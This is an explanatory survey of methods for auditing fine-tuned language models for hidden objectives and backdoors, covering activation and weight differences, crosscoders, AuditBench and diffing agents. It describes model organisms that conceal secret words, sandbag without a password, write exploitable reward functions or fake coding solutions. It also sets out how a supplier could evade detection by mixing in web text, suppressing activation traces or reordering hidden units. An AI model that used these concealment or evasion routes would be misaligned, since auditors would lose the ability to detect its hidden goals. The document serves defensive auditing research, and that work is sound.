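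The internal score was useful here because the matched control isolated the effect of the harmful answers. Behaviour in one setting was then consistent with the score. Kaplan did not test a model that hides a change on purpose, and such a model might answer well with reasoning on or off. The follow-up for A should therefore include situations where raters punish flattery.

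## Comparing activations without a fixed list of traits

Even with good controls, an auditor learns only about the traits on the list. A longer list would catch variant C, which the sycophancy score missed, but would still miss other changes.

### What a trait list leaves out

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the third rises when a model processes text about one company. The auditor now scores two traits, sycophancy and deference. Sycophancy has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Deference, which rises with agreement and falls with warmth, has the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0). A fourth variant, D, has learned to favour the company.

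| Variant | Shift from reference | Change in sycophancy | Change in deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0) | +5.0 | 0.0 |
| B | (0, 5, 0) | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| C | (4, −3, 0) | 0.0 | +5.0 |
| D | (0, 0, 5) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four shifts have length 5. C's shift shows up on the second trait, but D's shift is perpendicular to both trait directions, so D's profile is identical to the reference model's.

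In a space with d coordinates, n trait directions leave at least d − n dimensions in which a model can change without affecting any score. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so even 53 traits leave at least 4,043 such dimensions. A shift in a random direction would have on average about 1.3% of its squared length in the part of the space that 53 traits cover. Fine-tuning doesn't move models at random, so the real share may be much higher, and the auditor can measure it. If δ is the average activation difference between the two models, and P projects a vector onto the space that the trait directions span, the share is:

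‖Pδ‖² / ‖δ‖²

The share is 1 for A, B and C in this example and 0 for D. A low share means that most of the change lies outside the profile, but it doesn't show what the change is. To find out, the auditor has to interpret δ itself, which is just a list of several thousand numbers.

### The Activation Difference Lens

In October 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced a procedure for turning δ into words, called the Activation Difference Lens. It starts with 10,000 texts from an ordinary pre-training corpus, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. Both models process the first five tokens of each text, and the experimenter averages the difference at the middle layer separately for each position j:

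δⱼ = mean over texts of (hF at token j − hR at token j)

Changes that vary from text to text largely cancel out in the average, leaving any shift that the fine-tuned model makes on every text.

The researchers translated δⱼ into tokens in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to δⱼ. That step normally converts the final layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope uses a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers insert a scaled copy of δⱼ at the end, and the model continues the pattern with the word that best matches δⱼ. Patchscope worked better, and at the most informative position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

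They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding δⱼ at every token while it answered 20 everyday requests, using the highest strength that kept the text coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee". The tokens for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments", and when steered, that model answered the same request by urging the user to triple their risk.

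People can read too much into a list of words, so the researchers left the interpretation to an agent based on GPT-5. For each request, the agent received a steered and an unsteered answer, along with the tokens. It could then send a few prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded how well this description matched the actual purpose, on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only the unsteered answers but could send up to 50 prompts.

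The test covered 33 model organisms made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six were trained to conceal a word in a guessing game, and one was trained to express a love of cats.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
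| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a model with false facts about baking, the agent only had to name the topic. On a model with emergent misalignment, it only had to recognise either the subject or that the advice was bad. So the 91% mainly measures how often an auditor could identify the topic of the training data. If the tokens for A were all about finance, the auditor would know that the supplier had trained A on financial text, but an honest supplier might have done the same.

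Knowing the subject is still useful, because the auditor needs it to build a matched control without the supplier's data. The method also doesn't need exactly the right reference model. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared ten of the false-fact models with raw pre-trained networks instead of chat models, even though the difference then included all the post-training that had made the original an assistant.

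### Why narrow training leaves these traces

The researchers attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them all slightly better by representing baking all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so on other subjects.

To test this, they replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the corresponding part of the reference model's. With P now projecting onto δ alone, the new activation is:

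h = P hR + (I − P) hF

This replaces the fine-tuned model's position along δ with the reference model's and leaves everything else unchanged. If δ comes from overfitting, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text.

This happened in Llama and Qwen models. In Gemma 3 1B, the replacement worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data, but it also slightly worsened predictions of other text, by about as much as replacing a control direction did. The researchers think this Gemma model had moved so far from its reference that any replacement disrupted it. They used differences between pairs of activations from ordinary chats as control directions, because a completely random direction might have little effect on a model anyway.

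If the trace comes from uniform data, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers mixed 40,000 documents containing the false facts with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many ordinary texts as documents, text steered with δ was hardly more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text. However, the mixing also made models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared with the smallest amount of web text, and considerably smaller in the other two models.

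The same account explains why broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Chat data covers many subjects and tasks, so it doesn't help the model to represent any one subject all the time, and the changes from training may vary with the text and average out. Models adapted to a broad specialist field fell in between, with weaker but still partly detectable traces.

These results make it harder to generalise from model organisms to realistic models. A method might find a hidden objective in most narrowly trained organisms only because their training data was uniform. It could still miss an objective that a model picked up during months of varied post-training, such as a desire to please its graders. The method is more likely to work on models from the auditor's suppliers, because a customised model may well have narrow training data. But a supplier who wanted to hide the subject of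 that data could mix in a few thousand web pages, and an honest supplier might do the same to preserve the model's general abilities.

### Describing a difference in sentences

A list of tokens can suggest a subject but is a poor way to express a relation, such as giving harmful advice on that subject. Natural-language autoencoders are meant to produce fuller descriptions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two models together, rewarding them when the reconstructed activation points in the same direction as the original. They can score well only by putting the activation's content into words, so the training needs no labelled examples.

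Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether this also works for the difference between two models' activations. Neither part of an autoencoder is trained on such differences. Each autoencoder is also trained on only one model's activations, and those of a fine-tuned version may differ from them.

They first checked whether the verbaliser's descriptions reflect arithmetic on activations, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". From the activations for the first three words, they computed king − man + woman and had the verbaliser describe the result. Across about 30,000 analogies and four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. In some analogies, the third word alone might suggest the answer, as "Baghdad" suggests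 "Iraq". When they excluded the cases where it did, the rate was still 77% to 82%.

Next, they measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of fine-tuned models. For light fine-tunes of Qwen and Gemma, reconstruction was about as good as for the original models. It was worse for light fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B, especially on prompts related to the fine-tuning data, but still about as good as for the original Qwen. The autoencoder was no longer usable for a Qwen model trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

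Finally, they described the differences between four original models and versions trained to hide a secret word, 20 for each original. The prompts were ordinary requests that never mentioned the word, and for most of the trained models, at least one description named it. The best places to look were before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor could recover the word without designing questions or having the model write anything. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found in the 2025 auditing game that a feature for reward-model biases was active in every chat.

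Descriptions from other fine-tunes were a necessary control because the verbaliser mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every model. Finding either word therefore proved little.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three models with emergent misalignment to compare the autoencoder with the Activation Difference Lens and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. An agent used each method's output to describe the fine-tuning and received a grade from 1 to 5.

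| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Five prompts, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

The autoencoder did better than questioning alone but worse on average than the other two methods. Its descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The formats recurred in nearly every description, so the agent took them to be the main finding.

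Further training on differences helped much more in Qwen2.5 7B than in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers added a reward for naming the secret word in six of the hidden-word models and tested the verbaliser on seven others. On average, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% in Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% in Gemma. In Qwen, the verbaliser rarely gave another model's secret word, so it had not simply learned to list nouns. However, a single concealed word is much simpler to identify than an objective, and an auditor has no known objectives of the right kind to train on.

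### Finding the prompts where an imitation fails

Averaging over unrelated texts is a poor way to find an aim that needs a trigger, unless the training also left a constant trace. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look instead for prompts on which a model does something unusual. They fine-tune a clean model, such as the reference model, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The result is an imitation of the suspect that has seen only its everyday behaviour. They then run new prompts x through both and add up the disagreement over the layers:

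score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(himitation(x), hsuspect(x))]

If the trigger never appeared in the ordinary prompts, the imitation could not have learned how the suspect responds to it, so the score should be high. The imitation is also a kind of matched control, because it picks up the shift that any fine-tune causes, without needing the supplier's data.

One of the test models responds with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. The evaluation used 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without being told about any trigger. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, about 6 standard deviations above the average, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that sets off the behaviour. A group about obsession with another fictional series was 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor could make a good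 guess at the trigger from these two groups.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of each ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The eight models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. A Gemma model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests unless it sees a password scored 0.87. The auditor doesn't need the password, because multiple-choice prompts set off the behaviour.

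Results for political censorship in two Chinese models were much weaker. DeepSeek 7B scored 0.22 against a random average of 0.16, and none of its top ten groups was relevant. A model that cheats on coding tasks scored a perfect 1.00, but almost all of its post-training was on graded tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a high score there may show only that the model was trained in that area.

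Success with a new model would depend heavily on the trigger. A broad set of prompts is likely to include topics related to Harry Potter, but an arbitrary string of letters has no related topics to include. The researchers also asked for a few groups of prompts close to known triggers, which makes the rankings look better than those of an auditor who didn't know the triggers. The method misses any objective that operates all the time, because the imitation learns it along with everything else. The rating-seeking model from the auditing game might go undetected for that reason, though the Activation Difference Lens would pick up its constant trace.

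An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the Harry Potter case, the strongest version of this training pushed the telltale group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't evade detection without losing the behaviour. But in one of their milder settings, the group dropped to 31st, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which some attackers would accept.

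A high score also doesn't establish intent, and a person still has to interpret the ranked prompts. The researchers warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden objective.

### Crosscoders

The sparse autoencoders in the emergent-misalignment experiments used one set of feature directions for both models. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers proposed in 2024, learns a pair of directions for every feature, one in each model. It approximates both activations with the same feature strengths aᵢ:

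hR ≈ bR + Σ aᵢrᵢ

hF ≈ bF + Σ aᵢfᵢ

If the reference direction rᵢ has near-zero length and fᵢ does not, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned variant. An auditor could read the texts that activate such features to learn what training added. A feature can be active on a small share of texts, so the method doesn't rely on a constant shift, and auditors can apply it to broad chat training as well as narrow fine-tunes.

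The danger is that some features only look new. Training penalises a crosscoder for using many features or long directions, and this penalty can erase a concept from one side. Take a feature with strength 1, and suppose that a concept contributes a length c to a model's activation. The crosscoder chooses the length x that minimises the sum of the error and the penalty:

(c − x)² + x

The best choice is x = c − 0.5, or zero if c is below 0.5. A concept that contributes 3.0 in the variant and 0.4 in the reference model therefore gets lengths of 2.5 and 0, so it appears to be unique to the variant even though training only strengthened it. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, so both appear unique.

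*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites 2025 work, partly by the same researchers, that identified such problems, proposed improvements and found interpretable features of chat training. An auditor who finds a feature that seems new should check whether its direction also helps reconstruct the reference model's activations. If it does, training probably strengthened something the model already had, as it seems to have done with the persona features in emergent misalignment.

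### Reading the weights

An auditor who has both models can also compare their weights without running either model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested weight-based and activation-based methods on the same five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 4B.

Each layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one after the attention step and one at the end of the feed-forward step. Subtracting the reference model's matrix from the variant's gives ΔW, which a singular value decomposition splits into simple parts:

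ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the layer's hidden units, uᵢ is the direction the variant adds to the layer's output when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. For a LoRA fine-tune, ΔW is BA, so a rank-8 adapter has at most eight such parts in each matrix. Each uᵢ lies in the residual stream, so the experimenter can translate it into tokens, as with an activation difference.

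The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers would leave it unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues got better results from the weights with the J++-lens, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last one. This matrix needs to be fitted only once for each reference model.

One of the five models includes facts about whales in its answers when the prompt contains a certain string. The researchers scored each method by the rank of a whale-related word in its list of 72,558 tokens. They also made three versions of the model designed to escape detection. These are the ranks with the J++-lens, where 1 is best.

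| Version of the whale model | Weight difference | Activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 |
| Trained to leave no trace without the trigger | 1 | 368 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 |
| Only the matrices that read the residual stream trained | 261 | 1 |

The ordinary version never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger, but whale words had still become slightly more likely, and this shift was visible in the activations. Training for the second version penalised the model whenever the probability of whale words on such prompts exceeded one in a million. This removed most of the trace from the activations but not from the weights, which still have to contain the behaviour. Comparing output probabilities also failed on this version.

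The third version shuffles a layer's hidden units, which doesn't change what the model does as long as the matrices before and after them use the same order. The shuffling makes ΔW large everywhere, so the backdoor's effect on the weights is hard to pick out. The last version leaves the writing matrices untouched, so their difference is zero. Neither trick affected the activation differences, so an auditor would benefit from comparing both weights and activations. An attacker could presumably combine the tricks, but the researchers did not test this.

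The tests covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and each also had a version that suppresses the trace, for 12 cases in total. Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. Reading the activation difference did much worse when no single word summed up the behaviour. For example, one backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the highest-ranked refusal word came 3,731st in the activation reading of the fully fine-tuned version.

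The matched controls show that these numbers could easily mislead. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because both had trained on refusals. The researchers also searched for the trigger itself in the matrices that read the residual stream. For three of the backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked high in the controls too. The researchers could therefore use the weights to find what a model had learned to detect, but only by testing its behaviour could they tell whether detecting it changed the answers.

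The experiment's conditions also favoured detection. Between 20% and 50% of each training set showed the backdoor, whereas an attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset. The score depends on knowing the right word in advance. In the second version, the attacker also knew it and suppressed exactly the words the researchers would look for, so an auditor reading the whole list might still have noticed others. All the results come from one small model, with a single training run for each backdoor.

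### What a trait list still adds

Each of these methods could in principle have exposed variant D. The Activation Difference Lens, for example, might have shown the company's name among the top tokens. But the auditor would have to decide what the name meant after seeing it. With hundreds of tokens, features or prompts to look through, something in an honest fine-tune is likely to look suspicious too. In most of these experiments, someone who knew the right answer graded the results, but the auditor has no such grader.

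With a trait list, the auditor can commit to predictions beforehand, and a failed prediction counts against the suspicion that the model has a hidden objective. Without a list, the auditor has a harder time saying in advance which tokens would count against that suspicion.

Trait scores are also easier to compare than paragraphs from a verbaliser or lists of words, which have no common unit. If a fixed direction passes the calibration test, the auditor can report that A's score on it rose by 5.0 and a control's by 3.5. The auditor could instead count mentions of a target word in the text, but choosing that word is already a step towards a trait list.

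Once the auditor has extracted the directions from the reference model, measuring each new variant requires only a run over the same prompts, so testing twenty controls is practical. Activation-matched fine-tuning, by contrast, requires training a new imitation for every suspect. The Activation Difference Lens takes little compute because it needs only five tokens from each text, but interpreting its output takes more effort.

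The auditor can therefore use an open-ended method to choose which traits to put on the list. If the company's name came up for D, the auditor could extract a direction for promoting that company, then compare D with matched controls, including one trained on harmless text about the company. If D scored well above all the controls, the auditor would have evidence that D favours the company, which the name alone could not provide.

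## Results on models with known hidden behaviour

If the auditor concludes that variant D favours a company, only D's supplier can confirm it. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model already know it is there, so they can measure how often a method finds it and check whether a simpler method does as well. They can run these tests on AuditBench, the set of 56 models that play the fictitious assistant PRISM-4.

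### What the AuditBench models hide

Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models. Sheshadri and colleagues do not divide the behaviours into traits and objectives, but the earlier definitions suggest the following grouping.

| Closest to | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| A trait | Flattering users; deferring to users who are wrong; promoting itself; growing more peppy as a conversation goes on |
| A habit tied to a context | Giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback; defending the dignity of inanimate objects; inventing citations about AI safety; faking solutions to impossible coding problems; doubting specific AI regulations |
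| An objective | Withholding information that could harm animals; favouring Russia's geopolitical interests; making users emotionally attached; planting messages about AI welfare in synthetic data; writing reward functions with exploitable flaws |

Some of these placements are debatable. Self-promotion could serve a goal, and a model might favour Russia only because it has learned certain phrases about foreign policy. The team checked that each model showed its behaviour in suitable situations, but did not change the models' beliefs to see whether they would pursue the same goal by other means. AuditBench therefore measures how well auditors find hidden behaviours, which may not all reflect objectives.

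### How the models learned to conceal

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents about PRISM-4. To train concealment, the team used an automated questioner to extract confessions, then had another language model rewrite the answers without the admissions. The team trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning. It trained the others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of training concealment.

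According to the team's announcement in March 2026, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second round of training, and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. The document-trained models had been trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, which probably made it easier for them to put that behaviour into words.

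The first KTO models also had an unintended fault. They sometimes answered and then wrote the user's reply as well, because in about 11% of their training pairs the text to imitate was a user's message instead of the assistant's. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. When they compared three of the retrained models with the original Llama, they still found side effects, such as digressions and invented facts about PRISM-4. An auditor would also find such differences and would have to work out that none of them was the planted behaviour.

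### Thirteen ways to investigate

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, carried out the audits. In every configuration it could set a system prompt and chat with the suspect model. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each suspect model 16 times in each configuration.

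One configuration offered only chat, and each of the other twelve added a tool. Four of these tools need no access to the model's internals:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling has the model write a user's message instead of an assistant's.
- Text completion has it continue a text without any chat format.
- Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic, supplies 50 transcripts of its own conversations with the model.

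Three other configurations used "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together.

The remaining five tools use activations. Two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards its state when its answer is prefilled with the start of a confession. The other three describe its activations on 50 general prompts, using a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens or an activation oracle.

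None of the 13 configurations compared trait profiles. The five activation tools worked on the suspect model alone and did not subtract anything measured in the original Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues extracted persona vectors for pirate, cartoonishly evil, Shakespearean and paranoid characters, but used them only for steering. They dropped these vectors because steering with them brought out less evidence than the other two kinds of steering did. AuditBench therefore has no result on whether a profile difference can reveal any of the 14 behaviours.

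### Which tools helped

The table gives the share of successful investigations over all 56 models, for the configurations with a published overall figure.

| Tool added to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
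| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by prompting. With chat alone, the agent reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users attached, because the models showed these in ordinary answers.

Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO. The tool suits these models particularly well because it has them continue plain text, which is also what they were trained on.

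The activation tools helped most on document-trained models with supervised concealment training, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Activation oracles and steering with prefill vectors were the best of the five tools, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little.

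Models that had learned from conversations and then been trained with KTO were the hardest. Average success over all configurations was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. Each rate in this group comes from 224 runs (16 on each of 14 models). Even if every run were independent, a rate near 22% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the 2.1-point improvement may be due to chance.

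These rates are a limited guide to auditing because the agent had ten guesses, whereas an auditor deciding about variant A needs to know which guess is right. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the known behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't make the agent more successful. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

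In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called this useful tool. Scaffolded text completion reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but on those behaviours the agent with plain text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often output false confessions of misalignment, and the agent followed these false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as much as it did with chat alone. With the summaries, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60.

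Finally, the agent could have the right evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. For a model that fakes solutions to coding problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model's growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

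A trait profile would have the same problem. An agent investigating a model that grows peppier over a long conversation might see only a higher warmth score, and would still have to think of testing long conversations. A stronger agent might make this connection more often, which is a reason not to judge the tools only by how well Claude Haiku 4.5 used them.

Internal evidence helped considerably in one case. With chat alone, the agent found a document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoder features, which directed its attention to AI policy, and in 14 with activation oracles. However, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15 without using activations. No activation tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers, whereas scaffolded user sampling found the behaviour in 15 and 14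 of 16 runs on two versions of it. The model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent learned from these whom to impersonate.

### Reading differences in token probabilities

The AuditBench tools examined one model at a time. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned variant with its reference model through their outputs. These outputs are logits, the scores that determine how likely each token is to come next. For a text x and a token v, the method computes:

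Δ(x, v) = (logit of v in the variant) − (logit of v in the reference model)

It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. It records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes might give "cake" a slightly higher logit everywhere. Even if the increase is far too small to make the word appear in an answer, it can be consistent enough to give "cake" the highest count.

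Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixture, a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens were relevant. A GPT-5 agent given Diff Mining's tokens also described the fine-tuning more accurately than one given the Lens's tokens. The comparison used the logit-lens version of the Lens, but the Patchscope version had worked better in the Lens's original tests, so the margin over the Lens at its best may be smaller.

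The method was also applied to the Llama replication of the 2025 auditing game, whose model has 52 biases. A single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of them. The top four tokens were variants of "AI", while "Kotlin" (a programming language) ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which match a bias about Spanish answers.

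This is an impressive result for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model, but the researchers used the full list of biases to match tokens to them. They counted "Aluminum" as a match for a bias towards quoting atomic numbers, and "Tech" for one towards urging users to follow technological progress. Without the list, an auditor would learn some of the subjects in the training documents but not how the model behaves when those subjects come up. The tokens may also reflect training documents that describe a bias rather than any tendency to act on it.

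### Contrastive decoding and truncated weights

The same logit differences can also steer a model's answers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, amplifies them while the model writes. It calls the method adversarial decoding, and contrastive decoding is the more common name for the general idea. A simple version replaces each logit with:

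(logit in the variant) + α · (logit in the variant − logit in the reference model)

Suppose an ordinary word has a logit of 6 in both models, while a revealing word has 0 in the reference model and 2 in the variant. The variant would almost never write the revealing word. With α = 3, the revealing word's score becomes 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, and it overtakes the ordinary word. Kocher and colleagues point out that amplifying a faint signal may require an α so large that the text stops making sense. Diff Mining avoids this problem by only counting the differences.

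The workshop paper also tests a method that works on weights. Truncation keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference's singular value decomposition, and the auditor then questions the resulting model. A measure called the stable rank, computed from the strengths σᵢ of the parts, shows how much this leaves out:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank of a matrix is 1 if the matrix has only one part. If it has two parts with strengths 4 and 2, the stable rank is (4² + 2²)/4², or 1.25. An earlier post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, found that most matrices in an AuditBench adapter had stable ranks between 1 and 2. It hypothesises that the strongest part holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts hold the training to conceal it, so truncation, which removes the weaker parts, would make the model confess again. The post acknowledges that this is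 unverified.

To test the method, the researchers put 15 requests for confessions to each truncated model and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. They succeeded on 85% to 98% of document-trained models and 18% to 38% of conversation-trained ones. These figures are not comparable with the published AuditBench results that the post sets beside them. The post's example adapters belong to the Qwen3 14B versions of the models, while AuditBench's main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-5 may be a much better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5. A fair baseline would have GPT-5 guess from the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 requests.

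AuditBench may also suit truncation unusually well, because each model has a single behaviour and a separate round of training to hide it. On the model with 52 biases, truncation revealed no biases with one part per matrix and three biases with either two or three parts. The investigator first mentioned reward models with three parts. The workshop paper reports the same split between document-trained and conversation-trained models for truncation, and reports that adversarial decoding matches it. Adversarial decoding also works without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

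### Agents that question two models at once

An auditor can also compare two models by asking both the same questions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described "diffing agents" that do this over up to ten rounds, taking up to five answers per prompt from each model. The researchers told the agents to assume that the models are identical until strong evidence shows otherwise. They also tested the agents on pairs of identical models, a check that AuditBench lacks, and the agents seldom reported a difference.

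The researchers then gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as answering short prompts in French. The agents often worked out at least part of the rule, though they were better at finding the behaviour than its trigger. In a harder test, the changes were subtle, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code. An agent that could question both models did better than one with only the altered model in almost every combination of behaviour and trigger. In one run, the agent with a single model missed the indentation and reported that the model called nearly every dog and cat "Barnaby". That may well have been true, but the agent had no second model for comparison, so it couldn't tell that the habit didn't come from the hidden instruction.

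The method failed on the one fine-tuned model organism the team tried, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. The agents found that the model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. The differences that the researchers spot-checked seemed real, but none was the trained behaviour. The researchers attribute the failure to the model organism, because fine-tuning had damaged it in ways that were easier to notice than the hidden behaviour. An auditor could face the same problem with a real supplier's model, and a matched control would help there too.

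*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved method in which a language model compares outputs performed about as well as one using internal features from a sparse autoencoder, and usually found more abstract differences in behaviour.

### Scoring answers against a description of the speaker

A reader may not be able to find a hidden intention in answers that look harmless. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (October 2026), Oz Amram tests whether a raw pre-trained model can. The method places a description of the assistant above a conversation and computes how probable the pre-trained model finds the answer x. It then repeats this with a different description and subtracts:

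Λ(x) = log P(x | an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user) − log P(x | an ordinary assistant)

One answer gives only a faint indication, so Amram adds up the results for 30.

To produce the answers, Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct that it had a secret desire to harm the user but no opportunity to do so, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing groups of 30 of these answers from groups written without the secret prompt.

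| Scorer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained Olmo, using the two descriptions | 0.94 |
| Pre-trained Qwen, using the two descriptions | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1, asked which prompt produced the answers | 0.48 |
| The model that wrote the answers, asked the same | 0.36 |

So a careful reader may not always be able to see the text part of a profile difference, because here two judge models missed a signal in the text. An auditor who scored A's answers with the original model's activations might detect something similar, though nobody has tested trait directions on these answers.

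The method works only if the investigator starts with the right suspicion. When Amram offered six possible prompts, the method chose the correct one 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. A vague description of "a hidden intention" separated harmful answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95, but it also separated the answers of a model openly told to love owls from ordinary ones with an AUC of 1.00, so it was mostly detecting that the model had some unusual prompt.

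The secret was also in the prompt, not in the model's weights. Amram did fine-tune copies of Olmo on the filtered answers, and the method still distinguished these copies from controls with an AUC of 0.94. But the copies were no more harmful than the controls when tested, so they may have learned the style of the answers without learning a harmful objective.

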